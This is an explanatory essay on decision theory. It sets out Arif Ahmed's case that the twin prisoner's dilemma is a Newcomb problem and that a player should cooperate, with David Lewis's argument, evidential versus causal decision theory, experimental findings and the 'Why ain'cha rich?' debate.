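# Arif Ahmed on the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma as a Newcomb Problem

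## Why did David Lewis say that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem?

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose given what she believes and wants. Two players each get one chance to cooperate or defect. Neither can influence the other, but they think so much alike that each expects the other to choose as she does. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, thinks a player in this position should cooperate. He argued in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that beliefs about cause and effect have no special role in rational choice, and he set out the rule he would follow instead in a short introduction, *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021).

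The American philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and a puzzle known as Newcomb's problem differ only in inessential details. He also argued that in both, the rational player takes the money in front of her, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Ahmed agrees that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem but disagrees that the player should take the money.

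### Newcomb's problem and the two decision theories

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick described it again in a communication that makes up most of Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A Being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices presents a chooser with two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the second. The Being put the million in the second box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. The contents are fixed before she chooses, and she knows all of this.

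The obvious argument for taking only the second box is that people who do so almost certainly find a million dollars in it, while people who take both almost certainly go home with $1,000. The argument for taking both appeals to dominance. One act dominates another if it pays more whatever the rest of the world is like. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is in the second box, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking only the second box and 37 favoured taking both. The rest proposed ways to cheat or thought the set-up impossible.

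Nobody accepts dominance reasoning without some restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because she reasons that the effort is wasted whether she is going to pass or fail. She overlooks that studying changes her chance of passing. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a lecture chapter by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, explains the disagreement about what the restriction should be. One side allows dominance reasoning only over states that are equally probable whichever act one performs. The presence of the million does not meet this condition, because the chooser should be far more confident of finding it if she leaves the thousand. The other side requires only that the act have no influence on the state, and the presence of the million meets that condition.

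These restrictions belong to two rival theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news, or as Ahmed puts it, "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." An evidentialist evaluates an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by her confidence in that outcome given that she performs the act, then adding the results. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. A causalist does a similar sum but ignores anything the act indicates but does not cause. If she has confidence *q* that the million is in the box, she values leaving the thousand at *q* × $1,000,000 and taking it at *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The same *q* appears in both because her choice can't affect whether the million is there, so taking the thousand is better by exactly $1,000.

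Nozick took the causal side, partly because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both a fatal disease and a bent for scholarship. The son would slightly prefer being an academic to being a baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should choose baseball because an academic career would be a sign of the gene. The son's choice can't affect who his father is, only his estimate of who it is.

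Nozick also warned that finding an easy case with the same structure is not enough to settle a hard one, because one must also explain why the hard case seems harder. This warning does not apply to Lewis's argument. He claims that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem, so they are equally hard and an answer to one is an answer to the other.

### Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma

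In the usual story, the police hold two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for confessing. Lewis replaced the sentences with money. Each player has a transparent box containing $1,000 in front of her. Defecting, which Lewis calls "ratting", means taking the $1,000, and cooperating means leaving it. A player gets no reward for cooperating, but the other player then receives $1 million.

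| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | She gets $1,000,000; the other gets $1,000,000 | She gets $0; the other gets $1,001,000 |
| **She defects** | She gets $1,001,000; the other gets $0 | She gets $1,000; the other gets $1,000 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays her $1,000 more than cooperating, so it dominates. Yet if both players defect for this reason, they get $1,000 each, when they could have had a million each by cooperating.

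Others had connected this game with Newcomb's problem before Lewis. Nozick's 1969 essay contained a prisoner's dilemma between twins, which Lewis cites as a case where the other player is "an extremely perfect and reliable replica". Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem in its payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) with seeing that psychological twins face a Newcomb problem. Lewis thought that calling the puzzles "related" was an understatement, because he took the dilemma to be two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

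### From a predictor to a fellow player

Lewis describes a player's situation in three points:

1. She can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now has any effect on whether she gets it.
3. She gets the million if and only if the other player leaves his thousand.

Points 1 and 2 are true of Newcomb's problem as they stand. Only point 3 differs, since in Newcomb's problem the chooser gets her million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her thousand. Lewis starts from this version of point 3 and rewrites it until it refers to the other player.

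Lewis begins with timing. A prediction need not come before the thing it predicts, since scientists credit new theories with predicting phenomena they had already observed. The Being fills the boxes before the choice because this is a good way to ensure that the choice cannot affect their contents. The chooser would face the same problem if the prediction came at the same time as her choice, or even after it, as long as she could not affect it. For the same reason, it does not matter whether the two prisoners choose simultaneously or one after the other.

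The problem also doesn't need a predictor. Suppose that a computer runs a process whose result would justify a prediction of her choice, and that the result triggers a machine that pays out the million. Or suppose that people pay out the million according to the result, without realizing that it has anything to do with her choice. In both cases, her options and the connection between her choice and the million are the same as before, so it doesn't matter to her whether anyone forms a belief about what she will do. Point 3 then becomes the condition that she gets the million if and only if a *potentially predictive process* has the outcome that would warrant predicting that she leaves the thousand.

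Lewis's favourite example of such a process is simulation. To find out what someone will do, one could build a replica of her, put it in a replica of her predicament, and see whether it takes its thousand. The replica's choice is potentially predictive even if nobody looks. Lewis allowed the replica to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. Replicas vary in quality, but even a poor one may have some predictive power. Point 3 then becomes the condition that she gets the million if and only if her replica leaves its thousand.

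Lewis then observes that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, such as her fellow prisoner. If the fellow prisoner takes the replica's place, point 3 becomes the condition that she gets the million if and only if he leaves his thousand, and the problem is then the prisoner's dilemma.

Removing the predictor makes Newcomb's problem more general, and the replica and the fellow prisoner are special cases of that general version. So if Lewis's argument works, it shows that the prisoner's dilemma is one kind of Newcomb problem, though there may be others. A critic has to show that something Lewis discarded as inessential matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* names Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez among those who think the puzzles differ significantly.

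### How alike the players have to be

A stranger in the next cell is probably a poor replica of the prisoner, while Newcomb's predictor is usually described as nearly infallible. Lewis answers that the conflict between the two theories does not require high reliability, and he gives the exact level at which it begins.

Let a player's match probability be her confidence that the other player chooses as she does, given her own choice. This can differ between her two options, so let *a* be her confidence that the other cooperates given that she cooperates, and *b* her confidence that the other defects given that she defects. Lewis calls the average of *a* and *b* the "average estimated reliability". Let the million have value 1 and the thousand have value *r*.

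If she cooperates, she gets the million with probability *a*, so cooperating is worth *a*. If she defects, she gets the million only when the other fails to match her, with probability 1 − *b*, and she has the thousand in any case. Defecting is therefore worth (1 − *b*) + *r*. An evidentialist cooperates when

*a* > (1 − *b*) + *r*, which is the same as (*a* + *b*)/2 > (1 + *r*)/2.

If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the average match probability has to exceed 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers had worked out the same figure for Newcomb's problem.

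Suppose the match probability is 52% whichever way she chooses, barely better than a coin toss. Cooperating is worth 0.52 × $1,000,000, or $520,000. Defecting is worth 0.48 × $1,000,000 plus the guaranteed $1,000, or $481,000. At 99%, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. In both cases, a causalist still finds defecting better by $1,000.

The threshold is so low because cooperating costs so little compared with what is at stake. The left-hand inequality requires her confidence that the other cooperates to be higher if she cooperates than if she defects, by more than *r*, which here is a tenth of a percentage point. She needs a more reliable replica when the temptation to defect is larger. If the box in front of her held $500,000, *r* would be 0.5 and the threshold 0.75. A 70% match would then be too low, since cooperating would be worth $700,000 and defecting $800,000. As *r* approaches 1,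 the threshold approaches certainty, and at 1 the dilemma disappears because mutual defection pays as well as mutual cooperation. Lewis adds that *r* may be somewhat above 0.001 even with his original sums, if extra money matters less to people the more they have.

The formula is this simple because in Lewis's game defecting gains the same amount whatever the other player does. That isn't true of every prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Schwarz's chapter, two prisoners who both confess get five years each and two who both stay silent get one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. At an 80% match probability, the expected sentence is 2.4 years for silence and 4 for confession, so an evidentialist stays silent. With match probability *p* for both options, the expected sentence is *p* + 8(1 − *p*) years for silence and 5*p* for confession, so silence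 is better once *p* exceeds two thirds. This threshold is higher than 0.5005, but still well below the certainty of a perfect twin.

If the players are too unlike, or both tend to choose at random, or the temptation is too large, the case falls below the threshold and evidentialists and causalists will both defect. Lewis was willing to call even this a version of Newcomb's problem, since it meets his general description, though he conceded that it was a "non-problem".

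### Lewis's verdict

Above the threshold one has to take sides, and Lewis took the causal side. He granted that people who leave their thousands are justified in expecting their millions, and that people who cooperate with like-minded partners are justified in expecting cooperation in return. But he denied that these expectations were a reason to leave the thousand or to cooperate. A player should defect, he wrote, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if both are sure of deciding the same way. Her choice doesn't affect whether the other player defects, and she is a thousand dollars better off for having taken the box. It also doesn't matter whether the partners choose alike because both are rational or because both are prone to the same sort of irrationality.

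Ahmed favours cooperating anyway, for reasons discussed later, but he agrees with Lewis about why the identification matters. Some philosophers had dismissed Newcomb's problem as too bizarre to teach us anything about rational choice, and Lewis replied that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". But they are common Newcomb problems only if the people in them treat their own choices as evidence about the other player's. Ahmed thinks that some of them do. He rejects most of the other real-life candidates, as Schwarz notes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, but accepts versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

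## Can two real players face a Newcomb problem?

In the fourth chapter of his 2014 book, Ahmed looks for realistic cases in which EDT and CDT disagree. Newcomb's original puzzle can't settle which theory is better, because people's judgements about it are so divided. Causalists have therefore looked for more ordinary cases in which following EDT would plainly be a mistake. Ahmed considers remedial, medical, economic and psychological cases before the prisoner's dilemma. His main argument against these earlier cases is that evidentialists and causalists would do the same thing in them. They would act differently in the prisoner's dilemma, but neither choice is obviously wrong there.

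### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The best-known medical case is the smoking lesion. Susan believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a certain lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. She slightly prefers to smoke, but she cares much more about not getting cancer. A causalist tells her to smoke, since abstaining won't remove a lesion. An evidentialist seems bound to tell her to abstain, because smoking would be a sign that she has one. Almost everyone thinks that abstaining for this reason would be a mistake.

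Ahmed answers with the tickle defence, which begins by asking how the lesion gets people to smoke. It has two premises:

- **Mental causation:** the lesion leads to smoking only through its effect on what the person wants and believes before she decides.
- **Transparency:** Susan knows enough about her present desires and beliefs that her act would tell her nothing more about the lesion.

Suppose that 70% of people who crave cigarettes have the lesion, but only 5% of people who don't crave them have it. Most smokers have the craving, so smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. But Susan can tell whether she has the craving (the "tickle"). If she has it, her confidence that she has the lesion is 70% whether she smokes or not. Smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so an evidentialist also tells her to smoke.

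Bas van Fraassen tried to avoid the mental causation premise by imagining a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that Susan would then be choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and trying is no sign of the lesion. Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this reply in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* but rejects transparency. Ahmed suggests that someone ignorant of her own desires couldn't apply a decision theory at all. Schwarz answers that EDT and CDT only require a person to choose the act that is best given her actual desires. She could always do this without knowing those desires, just as people follow grammar rules they can't state.

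Schwarz supports the objection with a modified case. Susan believes the cause is a gene that gives people such an overwhelming desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. She doesn't have the gene but doesn't know this. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent news, and EDT recommends it. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, though he thinks it looks all right. If it is coherent, EDT gives bad advice in it, even if Ahmed might think the case unrealistic.

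This would be a problem for Ahmed's defence of EDT, but not for his view that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The tickle defence works by showing that an act gives the agent no evidence about things it doesn't cause. If the defence fails, more acts give such evidence, and there are more Newcomb problems than Ahmed thought.

### Why the defence does not dissolve the prisoner's dilemma

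In Ahmed's version of Lewis's game, Alice and Bob sit strapped to chairs that face in opposite directions, and play for the same sums.

If Alice and Bob are alike only in what they want, the tickle defence applies to them as well. Suppose Alice thinks they both have some desire to cooperate. She notices it in herself and infers that Bob will probably leave his thousand. Taking her own thousand wouldn't make her less confident of this, because her evidence was the desire, and she still has it. She would therefore defect under both evidential and causal decision theory.

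Ahmed answers that Alice may think she and Bob are also alike in how they reason, or in how they turn decisions into action. Alice can know all her own desires and beliefs and still not know what she will conclude, because she hasn't finished thinking. If Bob is weighing the same considerations in the same way, her conclusion is evidence about his. Susan's lesion is different because it gives her a craving but doesn't affect how she weighs arguments about what to do.

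Alice can face a Newcomb problem even if Bob isn't like this, as long as she gives enough weight to the possibility that he is. With Lewis's payoffs, she only needs to put the probability that their choices match just above 50%.

One could object that Alice will notice where her reasoning is heading, and so learn what Bob is likely to do before she acts. Ahmed suggests something similar about smoking, that a person who didn't know of her desire to smoke would discover it by deliberating. Schwarz points out that this comes too late, because once she is certain that she will smoke, she has already made up her mind. While she is unsure, the thought that she will smoke is still bad news. The same reply applies to the prisoner's dilemma. As long as Alice has a decision left to make, her cooperating would make her more confident that Bob cooperates.

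Schwarz thinks that realistic Newcomb problems are easier to find than Ahmed allows. In one of his examples, an experimenter gives a subject a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes, then shows her a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque box. Whatever she takes goes to her favourite charity. The experimenter tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, and that the opaque box holds $1,000 if she took only that box then and nothing if she took both. Her partner in this game is herself a day earlier, about as good a replica as anyone could find. The experimenter could be lying, because the subject faces the problem as long as she believes the story.

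### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Most people never play a prisoner's dilemma against a twin or a past self. Ahmed uses the false consensus effect to show that ordinary players might still see their choices as evidence of what the other player will do. This effect is the tendency to take one's own preferences and choices as a guide to how common they are. *Evidential Equilibria* (2015), a game theory paper from the University of Leicester, gives an example from surveys of American voters. Democratic and Republican voters could read the same polls in 1980, but 87% of Democrats expected Jimmy Carter to win the presidency, while 80% of Republicans expected Ronald Reagan to win.

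Ahmed argues that the inference need not be irrational, although the name suggests a mistake and some of it may be wishful thinking. A person's own choice is a sample of only one, but it is still evidence for someone who doesn't know how people generally choose.

A standard calculation shows how much evidence Alice's choice can provide about Bob's. Suppose Alice treats every share of cooperators from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and regards herself and Bob as two random members of the same population. The chance that both cooperate is then 1/3 and the chance that she cooperates is 1/2, so her confidence that Bob cooperates given that she does is 2/3. By symmetry, her confidence that he defects given that she defects is also 2/3. Her choice provides less evidence as she learns more about other people, but the effect fades slowly. If she had already watched 996 strangers play and seen them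 split evenly, the probability that Bob's choice matches hers would be 500/999, just above the 50.05% required with Lewis's payoffs. Two more strangers, also evenly split, would bring it below that threshold.

The calculation probably makes Ahmed's case look stronger than it is, because Alice already knows a good deal about her own tastes. She can work out whatever they imply about Bob before she chooses. Her choice gives her further evidence about his only if the two are still correlated given what she already knows. But with a million dollars set against a thousand, even a weak remaining correlation is enough for a Newcomb problem.

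*Evidential Equilibria* agrees with Ahmed that people reason in this way, but treats it as a useful rule of thumb rather than valid inference. It cites experiments by the psychologist Joachim Krueger in which giving people a distracting mental task did not stop them projecting their choices onto others. In other experiments, people projected onto human partners but not non-human ones, as one would expect if they were responding to likeness, however crudely.

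### What players do when they know the other's move

An evidentialist cooperates with a similar player only while she doesn't know what he has done. Once she knows, her choice is no longer evidence about his, and she should defect whatever he did. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) compared these situations by having subjects play a series of games that included a few prisoner's dilemmas. Sometimes a subject learned that the other player had defected, sometimes that the other had cooperated, and sometimes nothing. In *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2009) compared the defection rates with those from later experiments by Croson, by Li and Taplin, and by Busemeyer and colleagues.

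| Share of players defecting | Other known to defect | Other known to cooperate | Other's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% |
| Croson | 67% | 32% | 30% |
| Li and Taplin | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91% | 84% | 66% |

In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 37% cooperated when they didn't know the other's move, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 3% when they knew the other had defected. The same people played in all three conditions. Even if nobody cooperated in both of the known conditions, at least 18% cooperated without knowing the other's move but would have defected on learning it, whichever it was. This violates the sure-thing principle, under which a person who would choose the same act whatever she learned should also choose it without learning anything. The later studies found the same pattern, though in Croson's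 the gap between the last two columns is only two percentage points.

Kindness and fairness don't explain this well, because a player who wants to return a favour should cooperate *more* often after learning that the other has cooperated. In *Magical thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2017) offer a model in which each player acts as if there were some probability α that the other will match her choice, and otherwise expects the other to choose independently. With Lewis's payoffs, such a player gains α × $999,000 from cooperating and loses (1 − α) × $1,000, so she cooperates when α exceeds one in a thousand. This is equivalent to the evidentialist's threshold, since the two match probabilities add up to 1 + α. Daley and Sadowski note that in the games they consider, one can't tell an evidentialist from someone who believes that her choice magically influences the other player.

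This distinction matters a great deal for Ahmed's purposes, because a player who thinks that cooperating will *make* the other player cooperate is not in a Newcomb problem. A causalist with her beliefs would cooperate too.

Some evidence suggests that many cooperators are confused in this way. Daley and Sadowski cite a 1998 experiment in which Morris and colleagues varied the order of play without revealing the first player's move. People cooperated more when they moved first than when they moved second. An evidentialist has no reason to care about the order, but it would matter to someone who felt she could influence a choice not yet made. Robinson, Sloman and colleagues (2010), in *Causality in Solving Economic Problems*, found that people who assumed their own action directly influenced a competitor's tended to cooperate more. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that people may instead adjust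 their beliefs about the other player to fit what they already intend to do. In that case, the expectation of a match would be a result of the decision, not a reason for it.

Experiments on Newcomb's problem itself face the same difficulty. Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from a database of earlier players, and 65% took only the second box. Schwarz thinks these people arguably faced a genuine Newcomb problem, but Ahmed disagrees. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer experiments with opposite results. In the first, 84 of 99 people refused the thousand. In the second, 61 of 92 took it. The second experiment used almost the same story, but the researchers also told people that the predicting machine gathered its information beforehand, and tested their understanding of all four outcomes instead of only the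 two in which the machine is right. The cause of the reversal is uncertain, because the researchers recruited people for the second experiment through a different website and excluded about 70% of participants in each experiment for failing checks. They suspect that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as a causal link until something draws attention to the cases where it fails.

These experiments show that many people choose as if their own choice were connected to someone else's. But they don't measure how many of these people distinguish evidence about the other person's choice from influence over it, so we can't use them to estimate how common Newcomb problems are. This doesn't undermine Ahmed's claim that such problems are realistic, because he needs only a player who is clear that she can't affect Bob's choice and still treats her own as evidence of it.

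### Objections to Lewis's identification

Even if such players exist, some philosophers deny that they face Newcomb's problem. Jordan Howard Sobel accepted in 1985 that many prisoner's dilemmas meet the requirements of both puzzles, but doubted that all of them do. Two strangers who see no likeness between them can be in a prisoner's dilemma, yet neither learns anything about the other from her own choice. Lewis had already conceded that this case is a "non-problem". Sobel's objection therefore limits which prisoner's dilemmas count as Newcomb problems, but does not affect the case of Alice and Bob.

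Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, objects to Lewis's remark that these dilemmas are common. Countries deciding on trade barriers and firms setting prices deal with the same partners repeatedly. Defecting today may change how a partner behaves tomorrow, so a player can have good reason to cooperate on either theory. Woodward is right that repetition keeps many everyday dilemmas from being Newcomb problems, but Lewis's argument concerned a game played once.

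José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that a player cannot face both puzzles at once. She faces a Newcomb problem only if she is confident that the other player will choose as she does. But then, according to Bermúdez, she has ruled out the two outcomes in which they choose differently. She is left comparing a million each with a thousand each, and no longer has the temptation to exploit a cooperator that made the game a dilemma.

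Lewis's figures show what is wrong with this. At a match probability of 52%, EDT and CDT already disagree, but the player still gives a 48% chance to the outcomes she is supposed to have ruled out. Defecting is worth $481,000 to her, and $480,480 of this comes from the chance that she defects while the other player cooperates. Even at 99%, that outcome supplies $10,010 of the $11,000 that defecting is worth. It contributes nothing only if she is completely certain of a match. Someone certain that Newcomb's Being is infallible has likewise ruled out finding $1,001,000, so certainty doesn't distinguish the two puzzles either. Mark Walker replied instead that Bermúdez assumed without argument that the prisoner's dilemma is the harder of the two to resolve.

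Bermúdez answered Walker in 2015 by distinguishing parametric from strategic choice. A parametric chooser can treat everything outside her control as fixed, as a farmer treats the weather, while a strategic chooser has to consider someone else who is also deciding what to do. Bermúdez held that Newcomb's problem calls for parametric choice and the prisoner's dilemma for strategic choice. Walker replied that this distinction can't justify rejecting Lewis's view. Emil Badici, who reviewed the dispute in 2023, agreed, and also rejected Sobel's and Bermúdez's earlier objections. He argued that Newcomb's problem is enough like a game that two Newcomb problems side by side count as a strategic game.

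The distinction also seems to make no difference in Lewis's game. A causalist doesn't need to anticipate Bob's reasoning, because defecting dominates. An evidentialist needs only her two match probabilities, and her calculation is the same whether she got them from a predictor's record or from considering how Bob thinks. If Alice suspects that Bob will expect her to cooperate and take advantage of it, she should lower her confidence that he cooperates if she does. If the average of her match probabilities then falls below the threshold, she will defect even if she is an evidentialist.

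## Why does Ahmed think one should cooperate with a twin?

Ahmed's main argument for cooperating is that people who cooperate with a twin foreseeably end up richer. He also has an argument about which side has to prove its case.

### The burden of proof

Ahmed thinks EDT is the simpler theory because it needs no information about causal relations. He therefore prefers it unless causalists can find a case where it gives clearly worse advice. The twin prisoner's dilemma is not such a case, because neither choice is obviously wrong.

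Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, accepts only part of this. Ahmed starts from an agent's preferences about what she would like to learn, and under EDT she should then choose the option she prefers. To state CDT from the same starting point, he has to add many detailed hypotheses about how likely each act is to lead to each outcome. Schwarz answers that one could instead start from preferences about how good it would be if something were true. CDT would then be easy to state, and EDT would need the extra detail. He calls this comparison a tie but grants that EDT is conceptually simpler, which counts in its favour.

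Even if EDT is simpler, its simplicity is only a weak reason to cooperate. A causalist who finds it obvious that Alice should take the thousand won't agree that the case is neutral. Ahmed therefore also criticises what CDT recommends. In his chapter on the prisoner's dilemma, he objects that CDT's recommendations change abruptly, and in a later chapter he argues that evidentialists do better.

### The argument that cooperators end up richer

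Philosophers call this argument "Why ain'cha rich?", after the question evidentialists put to causalists who think themselves the more rational. Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price gave a version of it in 2012, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out in numbered steps. Their version concerns Newcomb's problem, but if Lewis was right that the two problems are the same, it applies equally to twins:

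1. On average, players who cooperate with a twin get more than players who defect.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Cooperating therefore foreseeably does better than defecting.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone playing against a twin to the foreseeably worse option.
5. It is therefore rational to cooperate.

If twins always choose alike, each twin in a cooperating pair gets a million dollars and each twin in a defecting pair gets a thousand. The argument also works when twins sometimes choose differently. Suppose 1,000 pairs play with Lewis's payoffs, and both twins cooperate in 495 pairs, both defect in another 495, and the twins choose differently in the other 10.

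| | Twin cooperated | Twin defected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | 990 players get $1,000,000 | 10 players get $0 | $990,000 |
| **Defectors** | 10 players get $1,001,000 | 990 players get $1,000 | $11,000 |

This argument doesn't require Alice to care about Bob, because it counts only the money she receives herself. If she valued a dollar for Bob at more than a tenth of a cent for herself, a causalist might also tell her to cooperate, since leaving her thousand causes Bob to receive a million. She also doesn't need to hope that Bob will repay her. They play only once, and an evidentialist would cooperate even if they were never going to meet again. But she would defect against an equally likeable stranger if she thought his choice had no connection with hers.

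### Which players to compare

Lewis had answered the argument decades earlier, in 1981. He wrote that causalists never had a choice about the million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Applied to the table, his answer means comparing players within each column instead of comparing the averages. Among players whose twins cooperated, defectors got $1,000 more than cooperators, and the same is true among players whose twins defected. Cooperators are richer on average only because most of them had cooperating twins, which they did nothing to bring about.

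But Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, conceded that this would not persuade an evidentialist. He looked for a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor leaves a million only for people who make whichever choice EDT condemns. No such problem is possible, because once the predictor convincingly announces that a choice will come with a million, that choice becomes the best news, so EDT recommends it. An evidentialist therefore can't know, as the causalist does when choosing, that the predictor has reserved the million for people who choose irrationally. Lewis concluded that the two sides were at a standoff.

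Ahmed accepts that taking the thousand is better given what is already in the other box, but he thinks this "looks beside the point". Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, disagrees, because he thinks practical rationality is about making the best of the situation one is already in. People who fly first class are richer on average than those who fly economy, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to become rich. Ahmed can answer that a traveller already knows roughly how much money she has, so she learns nothing new about it by buying the ticket. Alice, however, doesn't know what Bob has done, and her own choice is evidence about it.

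This answer depends on what Ahmed means by "foreseeably". The philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a bettor who can bet on either the Yankees or the Red Sox when the two baseball teams play each other. The Yankees win 90% of these games. A winning bet on the Yankees pays $1 and a losing one costs $2. A winning bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a losing one costs $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. An evidentialist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causalist bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

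Ahmed replies that what is foreseeable depends on what the agent knows when she chooses. Once the predictor has told the bettor that she will win, she can no longer use the teams' long-run record to judge which bet will pay more. Schwarz objects that this makes the argument circular, because judging an act by the return the agent can expect given that she performs it is already judging it by EDT. Ahmed makes a similar complaint about causalists. He grants that people who take the thousand do better in repeated trials with the contents of the box held fixed, but says that causalists have no neutral reason for caring about those trials. Schwarz agrees that they have none, but thinks Ahmed has none for his own comparison either.

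Ahmed also questions whether causalists can consistently rely on comparisons within a column. He takes them to assume that it is irrational to choose an option one knows to be worse than an available alternative. He describes a two-stage problem in which they seem to violate this principle. An opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a transparent box is empty. After choosing one box or both, but before opening the opaque box, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that it was wrong.

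A causalist may take both boxes and then bet that the prediction was right, since the predictor is usually right. Whatever the prediction was, she ends up with $25, but she would have ended up with $75 if she had taken one box and bet that the prediction was wrong. Paul Weirich replied in his 2015 review of Ahmed's book that the principle applies to single choices and not to sequences, because an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her. This reply removes the inconsistency, but it also means that causalists, like evidentialists, sometimes have to accept a result they could foreseeably have improved on.

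### Giving both sides the same chances

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, tries to settle the dispute in favour of CDT. He thinks we can judge who chooses well by comparing people's winnings only if they had equal opportunities. Suppose that the million goes to people whom an observer judges to have blue eyes, and that blue-eyed people also tend to leave the thousand. Those who leave it are richer because of their eye colour, not because they chose better. Wells says the same about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, only people with one kind of brain get a chance at the million.

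In Wells's own problem, everyone has the same chances. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is clearly foolish, because the contents are the same either way.

Wells then adds a light and a predictor who has forecast whether the agent will buy the box. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected her to buy it. In the other two cases, another coin toss determines whether it is on. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

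Assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong, and suppose an evidentialist looks at the light. If it is on, buying the box would show that it contains the cheque, for a certain gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice and an expected gain of about $2,667, so she buys it. If the light is off, buying has an expected loss of about $3,667, while taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, so again she buys it. But before she looks, she can tell that buying would be a mistake. She therefore pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing an average of $1,000 a round. A causalist looks, takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, and gains an average of $1,000.

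Ahmed answers in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that the comparison is unfair. At the first stage, the evidentialist knows she will follow EDT at the second, and the causalist knows she will follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen later and face different problems. Weatherson replies that the same is true of Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist expects to find a million in the box and a causalist expects to find it empty, so if different expectations make a comparison unfair, Ahmed's own argument fails. The twin version has the same difficulty, because each player expects her twin to do what she is about to do.

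Ahmed could respond that evidentialists and causalists with twins agree about what Bob will probably do if Alice cooperates and if she defects, and differ only about which she will do. In Wells's problem, by contrast, they disagree about what will follow from looking at the light. But this is because the evidentialist knows she will follow EDT afterwards, so it seems fair to blame EDT for her losses.

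Weatherson also constructs a game to avoid Ahmed's complaint. A chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who can't see the coin but has predicted her plan then guesses how it landed. After heads, "Up" pays 400 units if the demon guesses wrong and 40 if it guesses right, while "Down" pays nothing, so everyone announces "Up". After tails, an evidentialist announces "Down", because that will almost certainly pay 44 units, while "Up" would pay an average of 34. But her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, so she never gets the 400. A chooser who follows philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT always announces "Up", which tells the demon nothing about the coin. She averages 127 units, while the evidentialist averages 42.

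If the 400 were changed to any positive amount below 60, the evidentialist would come out ahead, though neither chooser would have any reason to act differently. Weatherson concludes that these comparisons measure which theory it would have been best to adopt beforehand. He thinks his game shows that evidentialists can't rely on the fact that they end up richer in Newcomb's problem, but he doesn't think it refutes EDT. Cooperating with a twin may still be rational, but it would need a better defence than the argument from wealth.

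### The charge of managing the news

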